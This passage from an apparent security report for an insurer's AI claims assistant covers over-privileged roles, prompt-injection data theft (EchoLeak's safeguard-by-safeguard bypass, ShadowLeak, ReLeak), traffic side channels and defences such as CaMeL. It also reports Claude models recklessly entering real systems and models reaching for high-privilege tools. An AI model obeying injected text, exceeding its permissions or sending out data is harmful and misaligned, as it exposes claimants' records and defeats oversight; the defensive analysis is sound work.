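| Vertex AI agents, March 2026 | Control of a deployed agent | All the project's stored files and some restricted Google software | Google changed its deployment process and documentation, and advised customers to supply their own service account |
| SageMaker, 2025 | A malicious model that a user loads | Reading and writing every storage bucket | AWS narrowed the default role and emailed affected customers |
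| AgentCore toolkit, April 2026 | Control of one agent | Other agents' memories, software and code-running tools | AWS added a warning that the roles are for development and testing |

Security companies produced all these findings in test environments. The findings show what the permissions allow, but not how often criminals use them. The Ray case is the most worrying because companies grant read-only roles freely and assume that viewers can't change anything.

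AWS told Unit 42 that the toolkit's roles "should never be used in a production system". That is reasonable for a tool meant for quick trials, but the warning does not narrow a role that a customer has already put into production. Torkura (2026), in *AgentCore or AgentSore*, reported in June that the toolkit still came with the overly permissive role. SentinelOne's *Understanding Threat Vectors in Using Amazon SageMaker AI* indicates that SageMaker's narrower default applies only to new roles. The insurer should check its existing roles, even if the provider has since improved the default.

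Some warnings about these roles are exaggerated. AWS's *What are the minimum permissions that I need for Amazon SageMaker?* says the default SageMaker role includes another managed policy, AmazonSageMakerFullAccess. The policy's text limits most file access to buckets with names containing "sagemaker" or "aws-glue", and to files with certain tags, although Orca Security says it gives full access to every storage bucket. The policy is still broad in other ways. It allows a role to read logs throughout the account, which could include the insurer's prompt log. It also lets someone start a SageMaker job under any role that SageMaker is allowed to use, including one with more permissions than their own.

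### Permissions held by outside software and internal tools

A company may also give broad permissions to another company's software. In August 2025, thieves used access tokens stolen from Drift, a website chat assistant sold by Salesloft. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their sales and support records. Each token let its holder act as Drift inside Salesforce without a password or a second sign-in step. Google's threat researchers reported in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (2025) that the thieves copied large amounts of data and searched it for cloud keys and passwords. Google said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected.

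The tokens gave the thieves access without having to break into those organisations' own systems or trick a model. A chat assistant may need to look up a contact and record an enquiry, but the tokens also let the thieves read support cases, where people sometimes paste passwords. A token limited to contacts and enquiries would have kept them out of those cases. Before the insurer connects an outside tool to its claims system, it should find out which records the tool can read, when its token expires and how to cancel the token quickly.

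An internal tool can be just as useful to an attacker. In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Binance's investigation, as reported by Futurism, the hackers prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal considered the hijacked tool, one of Binance's own, the only new element. If he is right, the main lesson is the old one about limiting permissions, because hijacking a tool helps a thief only if the tool can do something the thief cannot. Companies should therefore treat an internal assistant as a privileged account and restrict it accordingly.

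### Excess permissions without an attacker

Models sometimes use more authority than they need even when nobody is attacking them. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three low-privilege tools and three high-privilege tools, any of which could do the job. The low-privilege tools sometimes failed with temporary faults such as connection errors. The researchers counted how often a model used a high-privilege tool before it had tried all three low-privilege ones.

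Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. GPT-5.2 started with a high-privilege tool in only five tasks, but it switched to one in 13 tasks after one low-privilege tool failed and in 35 after two failed.

This test is strict, because a person who had seen two tools fail might also try a stronger one. It used simulated tools, and newer models may behave differently. It measures how models use excess permissions, not how many real agents have them. Companies may struggle to count those agents themselves, since most practitioners in the SANS survey didn't have a clear picture of what their AI could access.

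*FORTIS* (2026), another benchmark that involves no attacker, found several patterns behind such choices. Models tended to choose tools that required fewer inputs. When a request covered several items, they used one broad tool instead of calling a narrow one several times. They also chose a more powerful tool when the narrow one lacked an optional feature.

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found that merely telling a model how much privilege each tool carries often delayed its use of a powerful tool without preventing it, particularly after another tool had failed. Yang and colleagues got better results by training models to prefer low-privilege tools. The insurer can get a more dependable result by removing the powerful tools that its assistant doesn't need.

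In 2026, models did harm of this kind outside a simulation. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulated environment, but misconfigured tests left them connected to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software site. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) judged the behaviour misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and gave too little weight to signs that the systems were real. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

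The models showed poor judgement, but their permissions were also too broad. The testers intended the models to attack only simulated systems, but nothing on the network enforced that limit. A working block on outside connections would have protected the other organisations even if the models had behaved the same way. The insurer should also enforce limits on its test systems, because telling a test assistant "this is only a test" won't protect real claimants if the assistant can send real email.

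### What tighter permissions cost

With per-user delegation, an agent acts with the permissions of the person asking instead of those of a shared service account. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) would require agents to act only under a user's delegation. This is the natural fix for Hardy's problem, because the database can then refuse to return a claim that the handler may not read. But a nightly indexing job has no user, so it needs its own identity with narrow permissions. Delegation also gives the assistant access to everything its user can reach. A senior manager's assistant would therefore be a bigger risk than a trainee's, and both could still open any overshared folders that employees can already open.

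Short-lived task credentials reduce this access further, for example by limiting a token to one claim and ten minutes. As with LLMjacking, though, an intruder may be able to obtain new ones. Short-lived credentials also don't stop an injection that acts while the task is running, and if the time limit is too short, longer jobs fail before they finish.

Read-only access is a good default because it prevents the damage that is hardest to undo. In the GitHub example, it would remove 16 of the 40 tools. But the assistant can still reveal what it reads. The Ray case also shows that the insurer should test a role labelled "read-only" before trusting it. Read-only access also makes the assistant less useful, since an assistant that cannot send email leaves work for the handler. A good compromise is to let the assistant draft the email and have the handler send it from her own account.

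AWS suggests generating narrower policies from logs of what each role has done. It also recommends permission boundaries, which cap a role's permissions even if someone later widens its policy. Both take relatively little effort to adopt, but a person needs to check the usage logs. A month of logs would miss permissions the insurer needs only at year end, and would include anything an intruder did during that month.

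Human approval suits actions that no fixed rule can judge, but it becomes less effective the more often people are asked for it. *Access Control for Agentic AI* treats prompt fatigue as a security vulnerability in itself, because people who get constant requests start approving them without reading them. If each of the insurer's 18,000 monthly prompts led to two tool calls and a handler spent ten seconds on each call, approvals would take 100 hours a month, almost all of it spent on harmless lookups.

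Suppose the insurer instead asks for approval only when the assistant is about to email an address that isn't on the claim, and that this happens in 1% of prompts. The handlers would see 180 requests a month. Spending a full minute on each would take three hours, which leaves time to read them properly. Each request should show the recipient, the attachments and the reason the address is unusual. *Access Control for Agentic AI* also recommends offering a less intrusive alternative, which here could be a button to use the address already on file.

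## How prompts, retrieved documents and outputs leave the deployment

Even with narrow permissions, the insurer's assistant has to read private data to be useful, and that data can leave the deployment. Staff can paste it into outside chatbots, and malicious packages can copy it. It can also leave through the assistant's answers, its logs, its model provider, or the encrypted traffic between the assistant and the provider.

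### What there is to lose

A single prompt can hold parts of a medical report, a bank statement and an insurance policy. An attacker who reads the system instructions learns which tools the assistant has, and sometimes finds a password that a developer should have stored elsewhere. Outputs can contain conclusions that nobody at the insurer has written down. For example, a summary might suggest that a claimant's back injury predates the accident.

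Text can also be recovered from the search index, which stores it as lists of numbers called embeddings. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris and colleagues (2023) reconstructed 92% of 32-token passages exactly from their embeddings. The insurer should therefore protect the index as carefully as the documents.

The prompt log can be more sensitive than the claims database because it collects all of this in one place, without the database's limits on who may read what. It also contains questions found in no database field, such as "Is there enough here to refuse this claim for fraud?", which show what the handlers suspect.

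Deleting something from the log is also harder. If the assistant retrieves a medical report and then makes four more model calls to finish the task, each later prompt repeats the report, so the log ends up with five copies. Removing the report from the database leaves all five in the log.

### Injected text that sends data out

Prompt injection can make an assistant leak data to an attacker who never enters the network. For this to work, the attacker has to get text into the prompt, the assistant has to hold or be able to fetch data worth stealing, and some software has to connect to a system outside the network.

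The simplest way to send data out of the deployment is to put it in a web address, because the server that receives the request can record the address. If the model writes a link with a claimant's diagnosis in the address, a user who clicks it sends the diagnosis to the server's owner. An image with the diagnosis in its address is more dangerous because the browser requests it without a click. A tool that sends email or opens web pages can also send data out.

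EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a vulnerability that let an attacker use an image to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot. The security company Aim Security found it in January 2025. Ravia (2025) describes in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* how his team got past one safeguard after another.

| Step | Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
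| An outsider emails an employee | A classifier that looks for injected instructions | The email resembled ordinary business correspondence |
| The employee asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal files | No effective barrier between outside and internal text | Both entered the same prompt |
| Copilot follows the email and puts sensitive text into a web address | A filter that removes outside links from answers | The filter missed some valid ways of writing a link |
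| The browser requests the address as an image | A list of sites from which the page may load images | An approved Microsoft Teams service fetched outside addresses on request and passed the text on |
| The employee reads the answer | Copilot's references to its sources | The email contained an instruction not to mention it |

The employee did not have to open the email or click anything. The team also made the email relevant to many common workplace questions, so an attacker would not have needed to guess what the employee would ask. Ravia calls the central fault an "LLM scope violation", in which outside text directs the model to data that the text's sender could not read. This is another example of the confused deputy problem, with Copilot as the deputy.

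The attack could expose anything in Copilot's prompt, including the chat history and any files or messages Copilot had retrieved. The attack could not copy a whole mailbox at once, because each request carries only as much text as fits in a URL.

Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. It said the flaw had affected no customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Ravia believes that no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Customers could still have reduced the possible loss by restricting overshared files.

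The EchoLeak attack's main advance was to use prompt injection to steal data without the user having to click a link. Similar attacks had been demonstrated before. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw from February 2024 in which an injected email made Copilot search the inbox and hide the results in a link, which the user then had to click. Willison (2025), an independent developer, wrote that he had already seen this kind of theft demonstrated in a dozen products. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) calls the attack the first known use of prompt injection to steal data from a production AI system. This overstates the case, because the only known use was the researchers' own demonstration.

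### The same pattern in 2026

Researchers found several more leaks in Copilot during 2026. In June, *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) described how one click on a link could expose emails, meeting details, files and sign-in security codes. The link pointed to a genuine Microsoft address, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. The attack combined an injection with a timing fault in the software that cleans up Copilot's answers, and Microsoft's Bing search engine relayed the data.

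SearchLeak also received two different severity scores. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* reports that Microsoft scored it 6.5 because the victim had to click, while the National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, assuming the victim didn't have to do anything. Microsoft's assumption fits the published attack better. In August, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* covered another leak, CoSnitch, which used malicious links and false entries in Copilot's long-term memory.

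The closest successor to EchoLeak came from the same research team, now part of the network security company Cato Networks. On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three attacks on Copilot that again needed only an email and no click. One put the data in an image address and sent it through Bing, as NEXO CAUSAL's *ReLeak* (2026) explains. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that the other two used a link to a saved file and a piece of code. It adds that a documented block on outgoing traffic from Copilot's sandbox, an isolated area for running code, failed. Microsoft fixed the three flaws between 17 September and 15 November, and Cato knew of no real attacks using them.

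In *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, Faisal (2026) quotes the Cato team's conclusion that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells protection against such attacks, but the history supports its criticism. Microsoft closed each exfiltration path after researchers found it, and in EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak, an approved Microsoft service relayed the stolen data.

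Data can also leave from the provider's servers. In 2025, researchers demonstrated ShadowLeak against ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that browses the web and can connect to a user's Gmail. Hidden text in an email made the agent look for sensitive messages and visit a URL containing what it found. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the request came from OpenAI's servers, so an employer monitoring its own browsers and laptops might have seen nothing. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, and there is no public evidence of victims.

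### Three conditions for theft by injection

Willison attributes all these cases to a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. Theft by injection needs all three, so removing any one prevents it. The insurer's assistant has all three, and removing each has a different drawback.

| Condition removed | Change to the assistant | What the handlers lose | What an attacker can still try |
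|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | It reads policy wordings and one letter at a time, but no claim records | Checking a letter against the claim | Stealing that letter, which its author already has |
| Untrusted content | It reads claim records and policy wordings, but no letters, estimates or outside emails | Summaries of correspondence | Placing instructions in text that staff copy into claim records |
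| A way out | It shows plain text and cannot send email or load anything from the web | Automatic emails and clickable sources | Misleading the handler, or hiding data in a draft that she sends |

The first two changes make a claims assistant much less useful. With the third, the assistant can still read and write, so that change is usually the best place to start.

Restricting email to known recipients isn't enough, because the attacker may be one of them. If the claimant wrote the injected letter, an email to the address on the claim goes to the attacker. A rule that requires approval only for unfamiliar addresses would let that email through. Limiting each session to one claim would protect other people's records, but the claim file may still contain fraud notes or the highest settlement the insurer would accept. A repair firm could also use an injected letter to target the claimant's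 medical details in the same file.

The insurer could therefore allow the assistant to draft emails but not send them whenever a prompt includes text from outside. If 2,000 of the 18,000 monthly prompts end in an email and a handler spends 30 seconds checking each draft, the checks take about 17 hours a month across the whole company. More elaborate designs track which data came from an untrusted source and restrict only the actions it could influence. None of these measures prevents instructions hidden in a letter from causing the assistant to recommend a false claim, because that attack does not require sending data out.

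### Exposed logs and stored conversations

An attacker can read a prompt log without influencing the model if the log is open to the internet without a password, or if the attacker has stolen an identity that has access to it.

In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without signing in. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys, and let visitors run their own database commands. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported it. The discovery proves the records were exposed, but not that criminals copied them.

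Ordinary cloud security would have prevented this. The insurer should keep the log on a private network, require a named identity to read it and regularly test whether it can be reached from outside. It should apply the same rules to chat histories, debugging tools and backups, which may hold the same text. Developers often set up debugging stores in a hurry and forget to add them to the company's list of sensitive data.

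### Providers' copies and court orders

If the model provider stores prompts, as AWS does for some models on Bedrock, the prompts may be accessible to its authorised staff, an intruder in its systems or a court. A contract can forbid the provider from training on this text and require it to delete the text on schedule, but a court can order the provider to keep it longer.

In May 2025, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted themselves. The order came in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, who wanted evidence of whether ChatGPT reproduces their articles. Most of the users affected had no connection to the dispute.

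The duty to preserve new conversations ended in September 2025. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Removing names does not always hide who wrote a conversation, because people describe their jobs, illnesses and families.

The preservation order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or OpenAI API customers with a zero-retention agreement. Zero retention is stronger than a promise to delete later, because a provider can't hand over text it never stored. The insurer should check that the agreement covers the exact model and features it uses, since some features work by storing files or conversation history. Zero retention at the provider also doesn't protect the insurer's own prompt log from a court order addressed to the insurer.

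### What encrypted traffic reveals

Someone watching the network can sometimes infer the subject of a conversation without decrypting it. Web encryption hides the content of a message but adds only a roughly constant number of bytes, so the encrypted size still reveals the original size:

Encrypted size = original size + constant

Many assistants stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. An internet provider, a government or someone on the same Wi-Fi network could therefore record a sequence of packet sizes and pauses, which differs from one kind of answer to another.

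McDonald and Bar Or tested this on 28 models for Microsoft in *Whisper Leak* (2025). They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora and recorded the size and timing of the encrypted responses. They then trained three kinds of classifier to recognise the money laundering questions, holding back 20 of the 100 versions for testing.

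Each classifier's score combines precision, the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic, with recall, the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier flags. Guessing would score about 50%. The best classifier for each model scored from 71.2% (Amazon's Nova Lite) to 100% (Mistral Large). The paper's text reports 17 models above 98%, but its detailed results show only 12 above 98% and one at exactly 98%.

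In practice, very few conversations would concern the chosen topic, so McDonald and Bar Or estimated precision assuming that only one conversation in 10,000 did. For 17 models, they projected 100% precision while catching at least 5% to 20% of the target conversations.

The test was too small to establish such a low false alarm rate. For several models, precision was 10.5% at 50% recall, which is what one false alarm among about 2,340 ordinary questions would produce. Even if a test of that size produced no false alarms, the true rate could still be one in 780. At that rate, an observer who caught 20% of target conversations would get about 64 false alarms for each conversation correctly flagged. McDonald and Bar Or advise interpreting the projections conservatively. They also found that accuracy improved with more training data, so a well-funded observer might do better than they did.

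They tested three ways to disguise the traffic on GPT-4o mini, which was unusually resistant to these fixes.

| Fix | Attack score before | Attack score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add random padding to each piece of the answer | 97.5% | 92.9% | Extra data, amount not measured |
| Send five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in larger jumps |
| Add fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Typically two to three times the traffic |

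Sending tokens in groups worked much better for most other models. McDonald and Bar Or also judged that padding probably makes the attack impractical with current methods, despite the high remaining score. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined or never replied. The published scores predate these fixes, so they don't describe the current risk at those four companies.

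The insurer can turn off streaming for sensitive questions, which hides the sequence of tokens but makes the handler wait for the whole answer. An observer could still see the answer's total size and how long it took. A private connection to the cloud provider would keep the traffic off the public internet. These measures are more useful to a law firm discussing an unannounced merger than to a claims department, where the topic of a question usually reveals little.

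### Caches and isolation between customers

Providers save computing time through prefix caching. The service stores its calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when a later prompt begins the same way, so the later prompt gets a faster response. If customers share the cache, an attacker can guess how another customer's prompt begins and test the guess by sending it and measuring the delay. McDonald and Bar Or describe earlier work by Zheng and colleagues that demonstrated this kind of attack.

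The attacker has to share the cache with the victim and guess the text closely enough. This might work for a standard letter with one of 50 possible diagnoses filled in, but not for a long medical report whose wording the attacker doesn't know. Separate caches for each customer prevent the attack, but the provider then has to repeat more calculations. The insurer can ask a provider whether any cache is shared between accounts.

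The insurer could create a worse leak in its own gateway with semantic caching, which returns a saved answer when a new question means roughly the same thing as an earlier one. If an injury handler asks about a claimant's recovery and a trainee later asks a similar question, a cache that ignores permissions will give the trainee the saved answer without the database checking her access. The gateway should store the user's permissions and the claim number with each answer and reuse the answer only when both match. This makes the cache less useful because it can answer fewer questions.

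Ordinary software faults can also expose one customer's data to another. The 2023 ChatGPT leak that Moia and colleagues describe came from a fault in the library ChatGPT used for its cache, and some users saw the titles of other people's conversations. The insurer can't inspect how a provider keeps customers' data separate, but it can limit what a failure would reveal by sending fewer personal details.

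### Private data in a fine-tuned model

A model can also repeat text from its training data. Moia and colleagues warn that a company's fine-tuned model may reveal personal information, keys or proprietary material. This happens only if the private text was in the training examples and someone asks a question that brings it out, deliberately or by accident.

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2022) found that models reproduce more of their training text when they are larger, when the text appeared many times, and when the prompt includes more of the text that preceded it. The paper studied general training data, so its rates don't apply directly to fine-tuning on claim files. Still, the result suggests that removing duplicates would reduce memorization, especially of signatures, account numbers and standard letters that recur across many files.

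The insurer should assume that anyone who can query a fine-tuned model may be able to retrieve its training examples, including records the database would not let that person see. Deleting a claimant's letter from the training folder doesn't remove its influence from the model's weights, so if she has a right to deletion, the insurer may have to retrain the model.

Retrieval is therefore better for facts about individual claims, because the application can check permissions and delete documents. Fine-tuning is better for teaching a style or procedure, which the insurer can do with invented claims. Differential privacy, a training method that mathematically limits the influence of any single example, offers stronger protection but usually makes the model less accurate.

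### Blocking exits and filtering answers

An egress allow-list names the only outside destinations a system may contact. It can block a request only if it is enforced where the request starts. EchoLeak's request started in the employee's browser, ShadowLeak's on OpenAI's servers, and a request from the insurer's email tool would start on the insurer's server. A firewall enforcing the list around the insurer's server would therefore stop only the email tool's requests to destinations not on the list.

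Operators also need to check what each approved destination does with a request. Teams and Bing were trusted, but both fetched other addresses on request. Data can also leave through a site where anyone can open an account, and the malicious code JFrog found used Hugging Face this way. The claims assistant needs only the model service, the document store, the database and the mail system, so its list of approved destinations can be very short. An agent that researches suppliers on the open web would lose much of its usefulness under the same restriction.

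Reddy and Gujral compare eight defences against an attack like EchoLeak. They expect browser restrictions, lists of approved addresses, a controlled relay for images and human review to stop the final leak. Although a sentence beside the comparison refers to tests, they ran no experiments, so these are predictions. In the comparison, they also rate separating outside emails from internal documents as ineffective against the final leak, but they write in the text that it would have defeated EchoLeak. The claim in the text is more convincing, because an email that never enters the prompt cannot influence the answer.

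Output filters check the model's answer before anyone sees it. A filter that removes forbidden links has to recognise every valid way of writing one, and EchoLeak succeeded because Microsoft's filter did not recognise them all. It is safer for the application to display every answer as plain text and add its own links to retrieved documents. According to *Trust No AI*, Amazon fixed a similar leak in its assistant Amazon Q for Business by no longer turning the model's text into clickable links. The application should also remove invisible characters, which can carry data that a handler would not notice in a draft.

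### Storing less and controlling the keys

Redaction replaces names, account numbers and other details before the application sends or stores a prompt. It reduces the damage from an exposed log, a provider's copy, a shared cache or a fine-tuned model. But software that catches 98% of personal details has only about a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) of catching all 30 in a claim file, assuming the errors are independent. A detailed account of an unusual accident may also identify the claimant even with every name removed. And some tasks need the details, since the assistant cannot check whether two letters give the same account number if it sees neither number.

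Short retention is simpler and more dependable. At 18,000 prompts a month, a two-year log holds 432,000 prompts and a 30-day log holds 18,000. The main drawback is lost evidence. The LiteLLM master key leaked 136 days before an attacker used it, and a 30-day log would have no record of an incident that old. The insurer could delete the text after 30 days but keep each prompt's time, user, model, claim number and tool calls for a year. Investigators could then see which claims an intruder had reached, but not exactly what the intruder read.

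With customer-held encryption keys, the insurer controls the key that protects its stored logs and documents. Someone who steals a disk or a backup gets unreadable data, and the insurer can disable the key in an emergency. But the cloud platform automatically decrypts files for any identity that has permission to use the key, so a thief with the assistant's service account would get readable text if the account has that permission. The insurer should let the assistant write to the prompt log but not read it. The insurer also needs a careful recovery plan, because the data can't be recovered if the key is permanently lost.

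### Confidential computing

Encrypting stored data doesn't protect a prompt while the model processes it, because the machine has to decrypt the text in memory. An administrator with enough control over the machine could read it there. Amanna and Shinde (2025), in *Securing Generative AI in Healthcare*, call this the "data-in-use" gap and propose closing it with confidential computing.

Confidential computing runs the software in a trusted execution environment, an area that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine. The processor encrypts this area's memory and decrypts data only inside the processor, so the cloud provider's operating system and administrators see encrypted data. Before sending a prompt, the customer can verify the software through remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a record of what is running. The customer's system releases the data or its decryption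 key only if the record matches an approved version.

*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu et al., 2024) found that confidential computing added less than 7% overhead to most typical language model requests, and almost none for larger models and longer texts. Most of the delay came from encrypting data as it moved between the main processor and the graphics processor that runs the model, so a workload that moves data between them more often would slow down more.

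Amanna and Shinde, who work at Google Cloud and present a design for its platform, go too far when they say that these environments also resist physical attacks. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device attached to a server's memory to extract secret keys from protected environments on Intel and AMD processors. The attack requires physical access, so it is a bigger concern if the data centre is untrustworthy than if the attacker is remote.

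Attestation proves which software is running, but not that the software handles data safely. EchoLeak would have worked inside a protected environment too, because Copilot sent the data out in an answer. Confidential computing also does not protect a prompt log that the application saves outside that environment. It mainly protects against the cloud provider's staff and intruders who control the host machine. A customer of a managed model service can use it only if the provider offers it and lets the customer verify the attestation.

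## How the four threats combine, and where an attack can be stopped

A fraudster makes a small claim and uploads a repair estimate containing instructions for the insurer's assistant. When a handler asks for a summary of the claim, the assistant retrieves the estimate and the model follows those instructions. Without anyone having stolen a password or broken any software, it looks up 40 other claims and emails the claimants' bank details to an address that looks like a repair firm's.

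| Step | Threat class | Who could have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate enters the document store and search index | Supply chain poisoning, loosely | Whoever checks uploads, if the check covers text a person would not see |
| The model follows the text | None of the four; this is prompt injection | A reviewer of the prompt log, probably days later |
| The service account reads 40 other claims | Over-privilege | The database team, if it compares the claims read with the question asked |
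| The email tool sends the details out | Data exfiltration | The handler, if she has to approve the email, or the team that runs DLP on outgoing mail |

The first label is loose because a claimant's estimate is ordinary business data, not a component that the insurer chose to adopt.

Ordinary monitoring may miss every step. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) calls the problem a "hijacked authorized agent". The paper studies supercomputers, but its reasoning applies to the insurer too. The assistant passes login checks because its credentials are valid, and permission checks because its account is allowed to read every claim. DLP has difficulty detecting data that leaves inside a request the company permits.

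Their remedy compares an agent's actions with limits drawn from its task, such as which files it needs and how much data it may send. The limits alone detected 75% of attacks, and adding known attack patterns raised this to 100%. The team tested only four kinds of attack, all of which it built itself.

The insurer could use a simpler version. The assistant should read only one claim to answer a question about one claim, so reading 41 is a clear warning. This works only if the application tags each database lookup with an identifier for the question.

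### When an insider starts the attack

Suppose a claims handler wants medical reports that only the injury team may open. She adds a note to one of her own claim files saying she is covering for that team, then asks the assistant for the reports. The model treats the note as true, the assistant fetches the reports through the shared service account, and she photographs the answer on her screen.

This attack begins with insider misuse, and over-privilege again gives her access to the data. But the data leaves on her phone, so neither DLP nor a block on outgoing traffic would help. The prompt log holds the best evidence, because it shows her note and her question together. The injury team might notice sooner if it received a regular list of everyone who had opened its files through the assistant.

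The insider also has a better chance than an outsider of misleading the model. She can practise on harmless questions, and developers often trust notes written by staff.

### What the chances multiply to

If the steps are independent, the probability that an attempt succeeds is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Suppose, for illustration, that the model follows the estimate's text with probability 0.1, the assistant can reach the data with probability 0.6, and the data can leave with probability 0.5.

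0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.03

Each attempt therefore has a 3% chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%.

| Change | One attempt | At least one of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 78% |
| Chance that the model is misled falls to 0.02 | 0.6% | 26% |
| Chance of reaching the data falls to 0.02 | 0.1% | 5% |
| Chance that the data can leave falls to 0.02 | 0.12% | 6% |

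With no changes, a fraudster needs 23 attempts for a 50% chance of success. Closing most of the outbound routes raises that to 578 attempts, which would be hard to hide among real claims.

To get the same benefit from a more resistant model, the insurer would have to cut the first chance from 0.1 to 0.004. Current evidence suggests this is difficult. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested DeepSeek-v4-Pro with a fixed set of injections, and fewer than 10% succeeded even without a defence. A filter called PIGuard cut this to zero, but also cut the completion rate for harmless tasks from 89.5% to 54.4%. When the researchers generated new attacks against the filtered model, 8.2% succeeded.

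The handler's wording also affects how often attacks succeed. On banking tasks with an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, AutoDojo's attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the user fully specified the task and 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action open. "List the documents missing from this claim" is therefore a safer request than "Deal with this letter".

For the dishonest handler, suppose the first chance is 0.3 and the last is 1, because she can always photograph her screen. One attempt then succeeds 18% of the time, and at least one of ten succeeds 86% of the time. Closing outbound routes would not change these figures. If the assistant instead used her own permissions, and this cut the chance of reaching the reports to 0.02, her chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts would fall to about 6%.

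### When one failure defeats several controls

The 78% figure is right only if the outcome of each step is independent in every attempt, but permissions and outbound routes rarely change between attempts. Suppose the 0.6 and 0.5 instead represent the insurer's uncertainty about its own settings. Then there is a 30% chance that both weaknesses exist. If they do, at least one of 50 attempts will almost certainly succeed (99.5%), and if they don't, every attempt will fail. The overall chance of a successful attack is therefore about 30%, and the insurer can find out which case applies by testing its settings.

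A stolen key can make the risk higher than the simple calculation suggests. Suppose the insurer has closed its outbound routes, so that 50 attempts together have a 6% chance of success. Over the same period, there is a 5% chance that someone steals an administrator's key that can both read the database and change the list of approved destinations. The total risk rises to nearly 11%, and further work on the outbound routes cannot bring it below 5%. LiteLLM had this problem in October, when one owner's token let the attacker override several protections at once. The identity that runs the assistant should therefore not be able to change the controls that restrict it.

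Filters can also fail together. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) works through the example of an insurer's assistant, with detection rates chosen for illustration. Instructions hidden in a document get past the model's own resistance 80% of the time. A filter on the user's question lowers that rate only to 76%, because it never examines the document, and a filter on the answer lowers it to 42%. Giving outside documents to a separate model with no tools lowers it to 4.2%.

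Darapaneni and colleagues warn that real layers are less independent than this. Two filters may miss the same attack if they are built on the same family of models, or if both were trained mainly on English and the attack is written in Telugu. The insurer should test its defences together, with the same attacks, instead of multiplying the rates that each vendor advertises.

### Planning before reading

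Some designs limit the damage even when the attacker's text misleads a model. In comments published by OWASP, Wilson, who founded its LLM list, recommends "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled" and enforcing limits on what the system can do.

In 2023 Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model plans and can call tools but never reads outside text. A quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. Debenedetti and colleagues built on this in 2025 with a system called CaMeL, which *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes in detail. Suppose a handler asks the assistant to send a claimant a list of missing documents:

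1. The privileged model reads only the handler's request and writes a short program. The program fetches the claim and its letters, asks the quarantined model which documents are missing, and emails the list to the address on the claim.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It passes the letters to the quarantined model and stores the answer.
3. The interpreter tags each stored value with its source and with the people who may read it.
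4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the insurer's rules.

Text hidden in a letter can make the quarantined model return a wrong list, but it cannot add a step to the program. The tags protect against a different attack, in which a legitimate plan uses data the attacker chose. If the handler had asked the assistant to use "the address given in the letter", the attacker would choose where the email goes. The tag shows that the address came from a letter, so a rule can block the email.

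### Tracking where data came from

A program written in advance is awkward when the next step depends on a document's contents. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a more flexible system from Microsoft. Its planner works one step at a time and can read most tool results. When a result is less trusted than the conversation so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name.

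FIDES gives every piece of data two labels. One records whether the source is trusted, and the other lists who may read the data. When the system combines two pieces, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who could read both may read it:

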